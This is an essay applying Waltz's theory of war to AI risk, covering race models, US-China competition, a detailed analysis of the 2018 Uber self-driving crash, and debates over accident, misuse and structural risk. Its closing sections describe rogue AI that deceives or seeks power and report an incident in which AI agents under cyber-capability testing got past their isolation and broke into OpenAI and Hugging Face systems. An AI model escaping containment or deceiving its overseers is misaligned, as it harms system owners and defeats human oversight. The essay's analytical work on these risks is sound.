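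Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect the weapons even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They add that groundless fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire.

### Pressure from a rival

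Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the effect of structure on AI by quoting Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Work knew that autonomous weapons could cause serious accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so and put it at a disadvantage by "operating at machine speed". A better engineer could make such a weapon somewhat safer, but could not remove the reason for deploying it before it was ready.

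The two effects can reinforce each other. If one country deploys a fast autonomous weapon to keep up with a rival, every other country has less time to decide what to do in a crisis, and so more reason to automate its own forces.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of how competition can make AI developers careless. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

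Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

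Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the stronger one leads by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it chose a safety level of 0.8, its rival could win by choosing a level just below 0.5. Winning that way would be worth about 0.5 to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So the rival would cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay ahead.

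The cutting stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.6. To win, the rival would now have to go below 0.3, which would be worth slightly less than 0.3, and letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In general, if Δ is the lead, the leader's safety is

s = Δ / e,

or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. In this example the chance of disaster is 40 percent. With enmity at 1 it would be 70 percent, and with a lead of at least 0.5 and the original enmity it would be zero.

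Both teams want to avoid a disaster, and neither makes a mistake. The leader takes a large risk because it cannot count on its rival to stay careful, much as a hunter leaves the stag because he cannot count on the others.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With e = 1, µ = 2 and capabilities known to all, the race model gives a 42 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 67 percent for five, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability. Waltz also preferred two great powers to five, but mainly because five would find it harder to judge one another's strength and alliances. In the race model, not knowing other teams' capabilities can reduce the risk.

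### The danger of knowing more

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own and teams that don't know even that. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

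Ignorance is always safest, though it doesn't always remove the danger. When e and µ are both 1, the risk is 50 percent for ignorant teams and 67 percent for the others.

The case in the middle column shows why ignorance helps. If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a full point of risk for nothing. The loss is at least as large as the gain, so the team has no reason to cut. Knowledge changes this calculation. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose unless it takes risks, and knows this. A team that knows its rival is close behind sees that a small cut could decide the race.

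In the safest case in the table, teams don't know their own capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. This case has become less realistic because developers now compare their models on public tests.

This result is nearly the opposite of Fearon's argument about secrets. He argues that governments fight partly because each hides its strength, and that better information would help them find a bargain. The teams in the race model cannot bargain, so they use information about a rival mainly to judge how much safety to give up.

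### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, teams race to a single finish line and cannot stop. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how dangerous a shortcut is, and that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Later models change some of these assumptions. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), being careful has a cost and slows developers down, but the risk falls only on careless developers. The paper also examines when cutting corners harms society as a whole, since a race might sometimes bring benefits sooner at an acceptable risk. A 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues combines an arms race with a race for a patent. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, spending on safety can increase risk in this model by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, and closely matched competitors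 are especially dangerous.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice a government might face, between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. They put the risk of catastrophe for a state that races at 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses is safe but may lose the race.

A simplified example shows how the choice works. Two equally strong states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins nine times out of ten. A catastrophe costs each state C, whichever of them causes it. One state can then expect:

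| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| It races | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is below about 2, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that people who call an AI race unavoidable usually have in mind. Between about 2 and 22, each state wants to do whatever the other does, as in the stag hunt. Above 22, each would pause even if the other raced.

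Roussel and colleagues find these three situations in their full model, and a fourth in which the leader pauses while the weaker state races to catch up. They agree with the 2013 model that near-equality is the most dangerous position, and find that moderate uncertainty about who can win leaves more room for a pause. They present their model as an advance because it lets the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning. The 2013 model already allowed something similar, because a team that considers a disaster ten times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.1 and would take full precautions with a lead of only 0.1.

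*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that players will race however large the catastrophe might be. The example above gives a similar result if a state that pauses has no chance of winning against one that races. It would get −0.15C by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing. The catastrophe reduces both payoffs by the same amount, so its size does not affect the choice. The two papers therefore differ largely over whether one state's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. It does not if the rival is certain to race and win, but if each state can expect the other to wait, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

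These models don't establish how much risk real leaders would accept. In his May 2022 handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe makes a rough estimate using a war of attrition, a game in which two players keep raising the risk until one gives up. Under the usual assumptions, each player loses on average a third of what the prize is worth to it. If a leader thought winning would improve on the status quo as much as nuclear war would worsen it, they might then accept up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war. Dafoe expects a real race to be worse, because leaders may be overconfident, care about honor, or believe their own side is the careful one.

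### Three dangers of a race between the United States and China

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to the two leading AI powers. They see three dangers for a country that races to superintelligence: it may lose the race, the race may lead to war, or people may lose control of the AI that the winner builds.

People in the country that expects to win can easily overlook the first danger. The second has several causes. A race would speed up the automation of warfare, and a weaker power might hand launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were the stronger one. A state that saw its rival's AI improving at an explosive rate might attack to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage.

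Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last possibility. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centers over what looks like harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

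The third danger, which has no precedent in earlier arms races, is that a developer in a hurry has less time to find out whether its AI is misaligned. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang's warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The three compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, the slogan implies an enmity above 1, which the 2013 model leaves out.

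A race also needs at least two competitors, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has decided to compete. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in public China does not obviously talk or act as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-associated actors have almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. Some of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from it. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

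There is some evidence on the other side. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. But a company's plans do not establish what the Chinese government wants. Public behavior is also limited evidence about a program that a government might prefer to hide.

If Rendall and colleagues are right, a false belief could still start a race. President Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is racing for dominance, they may decide they must race too, and the Americans will then see the race they expected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had made a related objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its supporters may overestimate what the winner gains.

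### States have no regulator, but companies do

The third image explains this situation well because neither the United States nor China can appeal to an authority that would make the other keep a promise to slow down AI development. Dafoe calls this "anarchy" in his 2022 chapter, and thinks great-power rivalry is among the hardest things to govern.

Anarchy also helps explain enmity, which the race model takes as given. A state may fear a rival's success because nobody could stop the rival from using its AI against the loser. Two friendly states would have less to fear, so Wendt's point that anarchy does not determine how states treat each other also applies to AI.

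Companies, unlike states, compete under a government that can fine them, inspect them or shut them down, and courts enforce the contracts between them. A company that loses the race may lose its customers or go bankrupt, but the winner cannot legally seize its offices by force. Waltz compares states to firms in a market in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), but he notes that governments restrict how firms compete, with food and drug standards, antitrust law and laws against shooting a competitor, while in international politics almost anything goes.

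Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a similar distinction. They write that the main obstacle to regulation within a country tends to be that regulators lack money and competence. Between countries, there is also no common authority to do the regulating. Only this second condition is anarchy, though both leave a competitor free to cut corners today. A legislature can decide to strengthen a weak regulator, while states that want a common regulator first have to agree to create one and then obey it.

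Boeing's 737 MAX, which Dafoe mentions as a product of commercial racing, shows that even a weak regulator can restrain a company. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the safety certification. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The regulator then grounded the plane for twenty months, and Congress tightened the rules on certification. Airbus, a European company, also needed the agency's approval to sell planes to American airlines, so Boeing could not easily argue that safety rules would give the market to a foreign rival.

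AI companies do make that argument. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress, which Dafoe quotes, included the warning that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies". According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration is among the critics who oppose AI regulation for fear of losing ground to competitors. Anarchy among states can thus affect companies indirectly, by making their own government reluctant to restrain them, which is another example of Gourevitch's reversed second image.

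It is hard to judge how much of a government's reluctance to regulate AI comes from foreign competition, because companies that dislike regulation have an incentive to cite China. A partial test is whether a proposed rule would slow the country's leading developers enough to matter. Requiring companies to report serious accidents, for example, would take them little time. If a government rejects even that rule, domestic politics probably explains its decision better than international anarchy does.

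### What Waltz meant by structure

Even among states, AI's effects fit poorly with Waltz's own idea of structure. In 1979 he defined a political structure by its ordering principle, the functions of its units, and the distribution of capabilities among them. The ordering principle is hierarchy inside a state and anarchy between states. He dropped the functions of the units from the definition for international politics because every state performs roughly the same tasks. The distribution of capabilities is how many great powers there are.

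This definition does not mention technology. In 2000 Waltz explained that big changes in transportation, communication and war fighting strongly affect how states interact but "occur at the unit level", meaning among the states that make up the system. He thought nuclear weapons were perhaps the greatest such change in history, and that they had still left international politics anarchic. He would presumably have said the same of the railways. An AI that could find submarines would also leave the structure unchanged, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe use this capability as a leading example of a structural effect.

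AI could change structure in Waltz's sense by changing the distribution of capabilities. If it made one country far stronger than all the others, a world with several great powers might become a world with one. Some writers think AI could even end anarchy. But both changes would be much larger than most of what people now call structural risk.

One could reply that Waltz's definition is too narrow. Donnelly (2023) writes in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure* that political scientists still largely take it for granted, though he considers it neither accurate nor fruitful. Waltz deliberately left out a great deal because he wanted to explain a few large patterns that persist through centuries of technological change. But predicting what a new technology will do in the next ten years requires a theory in which technology can vary.

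### Offense and defense

In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis argues that anarchy is more dangerous in some conditions than in others, depending partly on whether attack or defense has the advantage. If a country can offset each dollar of its neighbor's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defense, both can afford to be safe. If defense costs more, each country can protect itself only by threatening the other, and it may have to strike first.

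It also matters whether other countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country that builds a fortress reassures its neighbors because a fortress can't be used to invade them, while a tank division could be meant for attack or defense. Jervis thought the world was most dangerous when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the difference, and safest when defense has the advantage and everyone can see who is preparing only to defend.

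Jervis argued that secure second-strike nuclear forces have much the same effect as a strong defense, even though no country can reliably stop a large missile strike, because an attacker would be destroyed in turn and both sides can have such forces at once. In these terms, an AI that could locate submarines would give attack the advantage. Jervis's theory thus explains why Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is dangerous, while Waltz's definition of structure leaves it out.

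Jervis's analysis also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concern about computer networks. They report that many people expect AI to help attackers more than defenders. States already break into each other's networks, partly to learn what attacks are coming, and the victim cannot easily tell whether an intruder is gathering warnings or preparing sabotage. AI may make this harder, since a model that finds software flaws is equally useful for repairing and exploiting them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether any new technology blurs the line between offense and defense, which is almost the same question Jervis asks.

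Jervis's approach also avoids the objection that anarchy never changes. Technologies such as railways, machine guns and missile submarines changed the way wars could be fought between 1910 and 1960, and such changes might explain why one period was more dangerous than another even though anarchy was the same in both. One weakness of his theory is that leaders act on what they believe about weapons, and they can be wrong. Many European generals in 1914 thought that attack had the advantage, but trench warfare showed within months that it didn't. Similarly, governments' beliefs about whether AI gives the winner of a race a decisive advantage may matter more, at least at first, than whether it does.

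### Harms that are nothing like war

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also name monopoly, job loss and the erosion of privacy as possible structural effects of AI. If larger AI companies can produce better systems at lower cost, a few of them may take over a market. Employers may replace workers because machines have become cheaper, and companies may collect more personal data because AI makes it easier to profit from it.

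A theory of war explains little about these harms. A monopolist may have no rival to fear, and an employer who replaces a clerk with a program is not doing so to protect itself from attack. The people who lose their jobs or privacy are usually bystanders, whereas in the third image the states that suffer from anarchy are also the ones competing under it. Economists explain such harms with theories of markets, which apply even in a country with an effective government.

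Dafoe offers a partial link through what he calls value erosion. Competitors are under pressure to give up things people value, such as safety, privacy or equality, when these get in the way of winning an important contest. If a rival is already collecting certain data, a company might collect it too, even though its managers would rather not. This is the same mechanism as in the race model, but it explains only the part of these harms that comes from competition. And where the competitors are companies in one country, their government can forbid the practice for all of them.

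## Why a single AI accident can fit all three categories

A scheme that covers harms as different as monopoly, lost privacy and nuclear war tends to put each in its own category. Waltz's three images, by contrast, are rival explanations of a single harm, war.

The three categories describe causes, and one accident can have several. Genes, smoking and diet may all have contributed to one patient's heart attack, and it would be odd to assign the attack to only one of them. Hospital wards are different because each patient goes to only one, so the hospital can count how many are in each.

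Waltz thought all three kinds of cause operate together. He writes that the third image describes the framework of world politics, while the first two describe the forces that determine states' policies (p. 238). In the book's 2001 preface, he adds that explaining international outcomes requires looking at states' situations as well as their characteristics (p. ix).

Many later lists of AI risks put each risk in a single category. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible. This helps with dividing up work, since vetting customers and testing software require different skills. But anyone who uses such a list to explain an accident may stop looking after finding the first cause.

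### Whose behavior would have made a difference

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse and accidents from structural risk by asking whether a change in one agent's behavior would have lowered the risk much. If it would not have, the risk is structural. They compare this case to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

The test can give different answers for a single event and a recurring risk. If a skier had stayed home on Tuesday, there would have been no avalanche that day, but another skier might have set one off on Wednesday. In Waltz's terms, the first skier is an efficient cause and the steep slope is a permissive one, so both belong in an explanation of the avalanche. This form of the AI scheme is much closer to Waltz's than the later lists are.

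### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report in November 2019.

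According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it disregarded her previous positions. It therefore treated her as standing still or traveling along the next lane, when she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

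The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it did not alert her during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

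### The operator

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes, the last time from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road and the driving system.

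This is a first-image explanation, because the first image covers stupidity and selfishness as well as aggression. It fits the misuse category less well. Watching television while she was supposed to be supervising the car was arguably unethical, but she did not use the car to harm anyone, and most people would not call this misuse.

Waltz's argument about 1910 and 1914 also applies to the operator. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, and the car hit nobody. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Her inattention helps explain why she didn't stop the car, but by itself it can't explain why the crash happened on that lap rather than the one before.

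The NTSB attributes her lapse to automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails. Other operators had similar lapses. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 others breaking its rule against using phones, even though it seldom checked its camera recordings.

Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. Perfect attention from the one in this car would probably have saved the woman's life, but if all 254 were equally likely to have a crash, it would have reduced the total risk by only about 0.4 percent. The crash therefore meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's tests for both an accident and a structural risk.

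### The company

Uber's self-driving division had more than a thousand employees but no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, the division cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had noted unusual events on a laptop, and a new tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do alone. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it increase the number of test cars.

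A second operator can make a large difference. This operator looked down 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. If two people each did so independently, both would be looking down only about 12 percent of the time (0.34 × 0.34). The second operator would have had the laptop to look at, which might raise the figure, but most people would also hesitate to watch television in front of a colleague, which might lower it.

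The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its self-driving system was on. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research group got broadly similar results with a real Volvo and a motorized dummy.

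The NTSB concluded that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency all resulted from an inadequate safety culture. This makes the crash an organizational accident with a second-image explanation. Uber had used motorized dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but its software had no provision for jaywalkers.

### What the 2019 article got wrong

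Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their account nine months before the NTSB finished its investigation. They wrote that the car had detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers supposedly feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors.

The NTSB found that the car had detected something early enough but had not recognized the danger until 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the commentators who first blamed its "brittle" vision were partly right. The car also had two braking systems, Volvo's and Uber's. Uber disabled Volvo's because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands. Uber delayed its own system's braking to avoid sudden maneuvers after false alarms. The NTSB does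 not mention a fear of looking bad as a reason for either decision.

Uber and Volvo supplied these technical reasons, and both had an interest in sounding reasonable. The problems were also solvable. By the time Uber resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority. To explain why it had not done this earlier, we have to look at the company's priorities, and possibly at the pressure it was under.

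### Competition and state oversight

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wrote that Uber's engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. This pressure was partly internal, since the engineers feared for their careers, and partly external, since the unit's prospects depended on the market. The pressure may well have been real, but the claim comes from press reports, and the NTSB does not list competition among its findings. Uber wanted more cars on the road, which is consistent with a race against other developers, but a company without rivals might also want to finish its testing sooner.

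The evidence about state oversight is better. Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan or apply for a permit. The governor had set up an oversight committee for self-driving vehicles in 2015, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. One of its representatives told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation". The NTSB found that insufficient oversight by the Arizona transportation department contributed to the crash.

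Arizona was also competing with other states. In December 2016 California stopped Uber from testing there without a permit, and Uber sent its cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. A state with stricter rules may lose companies to a neighbor with looser ones, which is a structural explanation for weak rules. The federal government offered only voluntary guidance at the time, but it could have set the same rules for both states, so they weren't in anarchy in Waltz's sense.

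Arizona's weak oversight allowed any company to test self-driving cars carelessly. It does not explain why the crash involved Uber, because Waymo was testing in a neighboring city under the same state rules. Uber's own practices help explain why it tested carelessly. Luck also played a part, so one death is not enough to compare the two companies' safety.

The counterfactual test gives these results for the crash:

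| What could have been different | Likely effect | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | She probably stops or slows the car in time | First image |
| Uber leaves Volvo's braking on | The car probably misses the woman or hits her at low speed | Second image |
| Uber keeps two operators in each car | The chance that somebody sees her improves | Second image |
| Arizona reviews safety plans before testing | Uncertain, because it depends on what reviewers would have required | Structural |
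| Uber faces less competition | Unknown | Structural |

The likely effects of a change are harder to establish toward the bottom of the table, which may be one reason investigators and courts concentrate on the last person in the chain. But a change near the bottom could affect hundreds of cars, including other companies' cars.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. One went to Uber, two to Arizona, two to the federal road safety agency and one to an association of state officials. To prevent future crashes, an agency may reasonably focus on something other than the most immediate cause of the crash it investigated.

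### Whether "accident" hides negligence

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the crash in Tempe "was not an accident". He thought that accidents were unforeseeable and that this crash was predictable except for its exact time and place.

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) made the same complaint about discussions of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He argued that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable and absolves the people who built or deployed the system, when they should have known better. He also objected that "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the result. Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. These people don't clearly fit either category. He later clarified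 that he objected mainly to the division, rather than to either word.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under Krueger's post that "accident" can suggest someone is to blame when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thinks "structural" is the term that sounds as if no particular person or organization was at fault. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident had assigned plenty of blame.

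Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point. But he worried that blaming developers would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Shah is right about how people use the word, as Boeing and Three Mile Island show. Krueger's objection to the division is stronger. A company that knowingly takes a chance with other people's lives differs from one that could not have foreseen the danger, and the word "accident" covers both. A commenter on the post by Clarke and Whittlestone about structural risk suggested borrowing a scale from law:

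- Intent: someone wants the harm.
- Oblique intent: someone knows that the harm will follow as a side effect.
- Recklessness: someone knows that there is a chance of harm.
- Negligence: someone should have known that there was a chance of harm.
- Accident: nobody could have been expected to know.

By these definitions, very little about the Tempe crash was an accident. Uber knew people crossed outside crosswalks, and the operator knew Uber had forbidden phones. In 2019 Arizona prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, according to Smart Cities Dive. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona requires recklessness, and received three years of probation.

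The scale grades what people knew and wanted, so it is useful for deciding how much to blame them but less useful for explaining why they took the risk. Greed, poor supervision or fear that a competitor will finish first could each explain an engineer's recklessness.

### How much of the risk is structural

Krueger thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as an introduction. But Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure as a perspective and reject such estimates. They suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce it.

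Their own treatment of the Uber crash shows why. They list it as a risk with structural causes and add that one could also describe it as an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence. (They mistakenly say that the crash killed a passenger.)

Suppose investigators study 100 crashes and find that attentive operators would have prevented 70, better company practices 60, and stricter state rules 40. The numbers add up to 170 because there was more than one way to prevent many of the crashes. One person can truthfully say that most of these crashes came from inattentive operators, and another that most came from badly run companies. Statements like Krueger's are therefore compatible with the view that most of the risk comes from careless developers, unless each risk has to go in only one category.

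Assigning each risk to a single category requires a rule for mixed cases. In the discussion under Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger considered someone who tries to become a dictator using AI but loses control of it. He would count this as an accident, because what the person wanted makes no difference if they can't control the AI. That rule is sensible for predicting how the disaster would unfold, but it leaves out the ambition that led the person to build the AI, which a first-image writer would want to explain.

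In a later comment, a co-author of the post on structural risk preferred to drop the categories, writing that when something goes wrong, the reason can be ill intent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could still call a risk an accident if it came mostly from incompetence, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean.

This list is simpler, but it does not match Waltz's images one to one. Ill intent and incompetence both belong to the first image. "Incentives" covers both an engineer's fear for his job and his company's fear of its rivals, so it combines second-image and third-image causes. Uber's lack of a safety department does not clearly fit any of the list's three causes. It was a failure of the organization, and could have led to a crash even if everyone was competent and meant well.

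### Structure behind everything

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), Kilian goes further than Clarke and Whittlestone by treating structural forces as the foundation of most other AI risks. He divides structural risks into three kinds, according to the direction of cause and effect. In the first, an existing social condition leads to a dangerous use of AI, as when competition pushes a developer to release a model before testing it properly. In the second, an AI system changes the conditions in which people act, as social media algorithms may have changed politics. In the third, these two effects strengthen each other in a feedback loop.

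Kilian admits that this is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. In the Tempe case, the promise of self-driving cars gave states a reason to compete for developers. That competition led to weak rules, which made testing easier, and more testing could strengthen the promise. Which of these counts as the first cause depends partly on where the account begins. The feedback loops are still a useful addition, because a technology can change the incentives that produced it.

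Waltz also treated structure as the cause underlying the others, so the argument about 1910 and 1914 is an objection to both men's views. Competition among developers may underlie most AI accidents, but it does not explain why some developers have more of them than others.

### Which objections apply to Waltz

Krueger's objection to dividing risks into accidents and misuse does little to weaken Waltz's account, since Waltz expected his three kinds of cause to combine. The objection does apply to readers who classify wars by image, calling one a first-image war and another a third-image war.

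Shah's remark that "structural" seems to blame nobody applies more directly to Waltz's account of war. If anarchy caused the First World War, the ministers and generals who chose to fight may seem excused. Waltz can reply that a permissive cause excuses nobody, just as weak policing does not excuse a bank robber. But the word "structural" can still encourage people to excuse them, whatever the theory behind it.

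The most serious question for Waltz is what "mostly" means, because he asked where the major causes of war are found. In his 2001 preface, he lists the causal weight of the forces in the three images among the questions that still concern scholars (p. xi). The question may have no answer for a single event. If an attentive operator and a working brake would each have prevented the crash in Tempe, there is no obvious sense in which one was 60 percent of the cause and the other 40.

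Weighting the causes makes more sense across many events than for a single one, because one can ask how much less often something would happen if one condition changed. That is easier to study for AI accidents than for Waltz's wars, since nobody can give half the world's countries a common government and count the wars that follow. Researchers can compare how often test cars crash with one operator and with two, or in US states with strict and lax rules. But when the NTSB published its report in 2019, no comprehensive study had measured whether the states' rules made testing safer.

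## AI systems as actors in their own right

We can explain the crash in Tempe without attributing motives to the car. Its software misjudged where a woman was walking, and the only motives involved were those of the operator, the company and the state. Waltz treats weapons the same way: rifles and atomic bombs change what people and states can do, but only people and states make choices.

AI systems that act on their own goals are the largest gap in the pairing of Waltz's images with AI risks. A misaligned AI system may plan and get around obstacles in pursuit of goals that nobody gave it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories would class the resulting harm as an accident, because nobody intended the system's behavior. But "accident" is probably the wrong word for harm that results from a system carrying out its own plans.

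Waltz treated states as actors because a country sometimes has to make a single choice. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A company has no human qualities but counts as an actor because of its position and effects, and on the paper's account an AI system can count for the same reason, whether or not it is conscious.

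Systems that screen job applicants or decide on loans have a lot of influence, but they normally exercise it on behalf of an employer or a bank. To be misaligned, a system must also steer toward a result that its owner does not want, and keep doing so when conditions change.

### A fourth category

Some newer schemes give misaligned AI a category of its own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of catastrophe and describes the cause of each: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). The first three match Waltz's images fairly well, and the organizational category provides a counterpart to the second image, which other AI schemes lack.

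The fourth, rogue AI, has no counterpart in Waltz. "Internal" here refers to the inside of the AI system, not the internal character of states. A rogue AI may push a badly chosen objective to an extreme, or its goals may drift as its surroundings change. It may also seek power or deceive people as a means to another goal.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence whose first author, Rohin Shah, had earlier defended the word "accident" against Krueger. The paper divides risks differently, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user acts against the developer's wishes, and in misalignment the AI system knowingly does so. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it, as the car in Tempe did. Structural risks arise among many people, organizations or AI systems, and roughly meet the test that Zwetsloot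 and Dafoe proposed.

| Waltz's image | The 2023 scheme | The 2025 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| First | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Second | Organizational risks | Mistakes, where an organization is to blame |
| Third | AI race | Structural risks |
| None | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |

The DeepMind paper thus splits the old accident category according to what the AI system knew. This distinction made little sense for the car in Tempe, but much more sense by the summer of 2026.

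### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It gave AI agents a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in which an agent attacks a practice program and retrieves a piece of data as proof of success. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these barriers and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face's systems. Robinson later cited the Hugging Face breach when he resigned.

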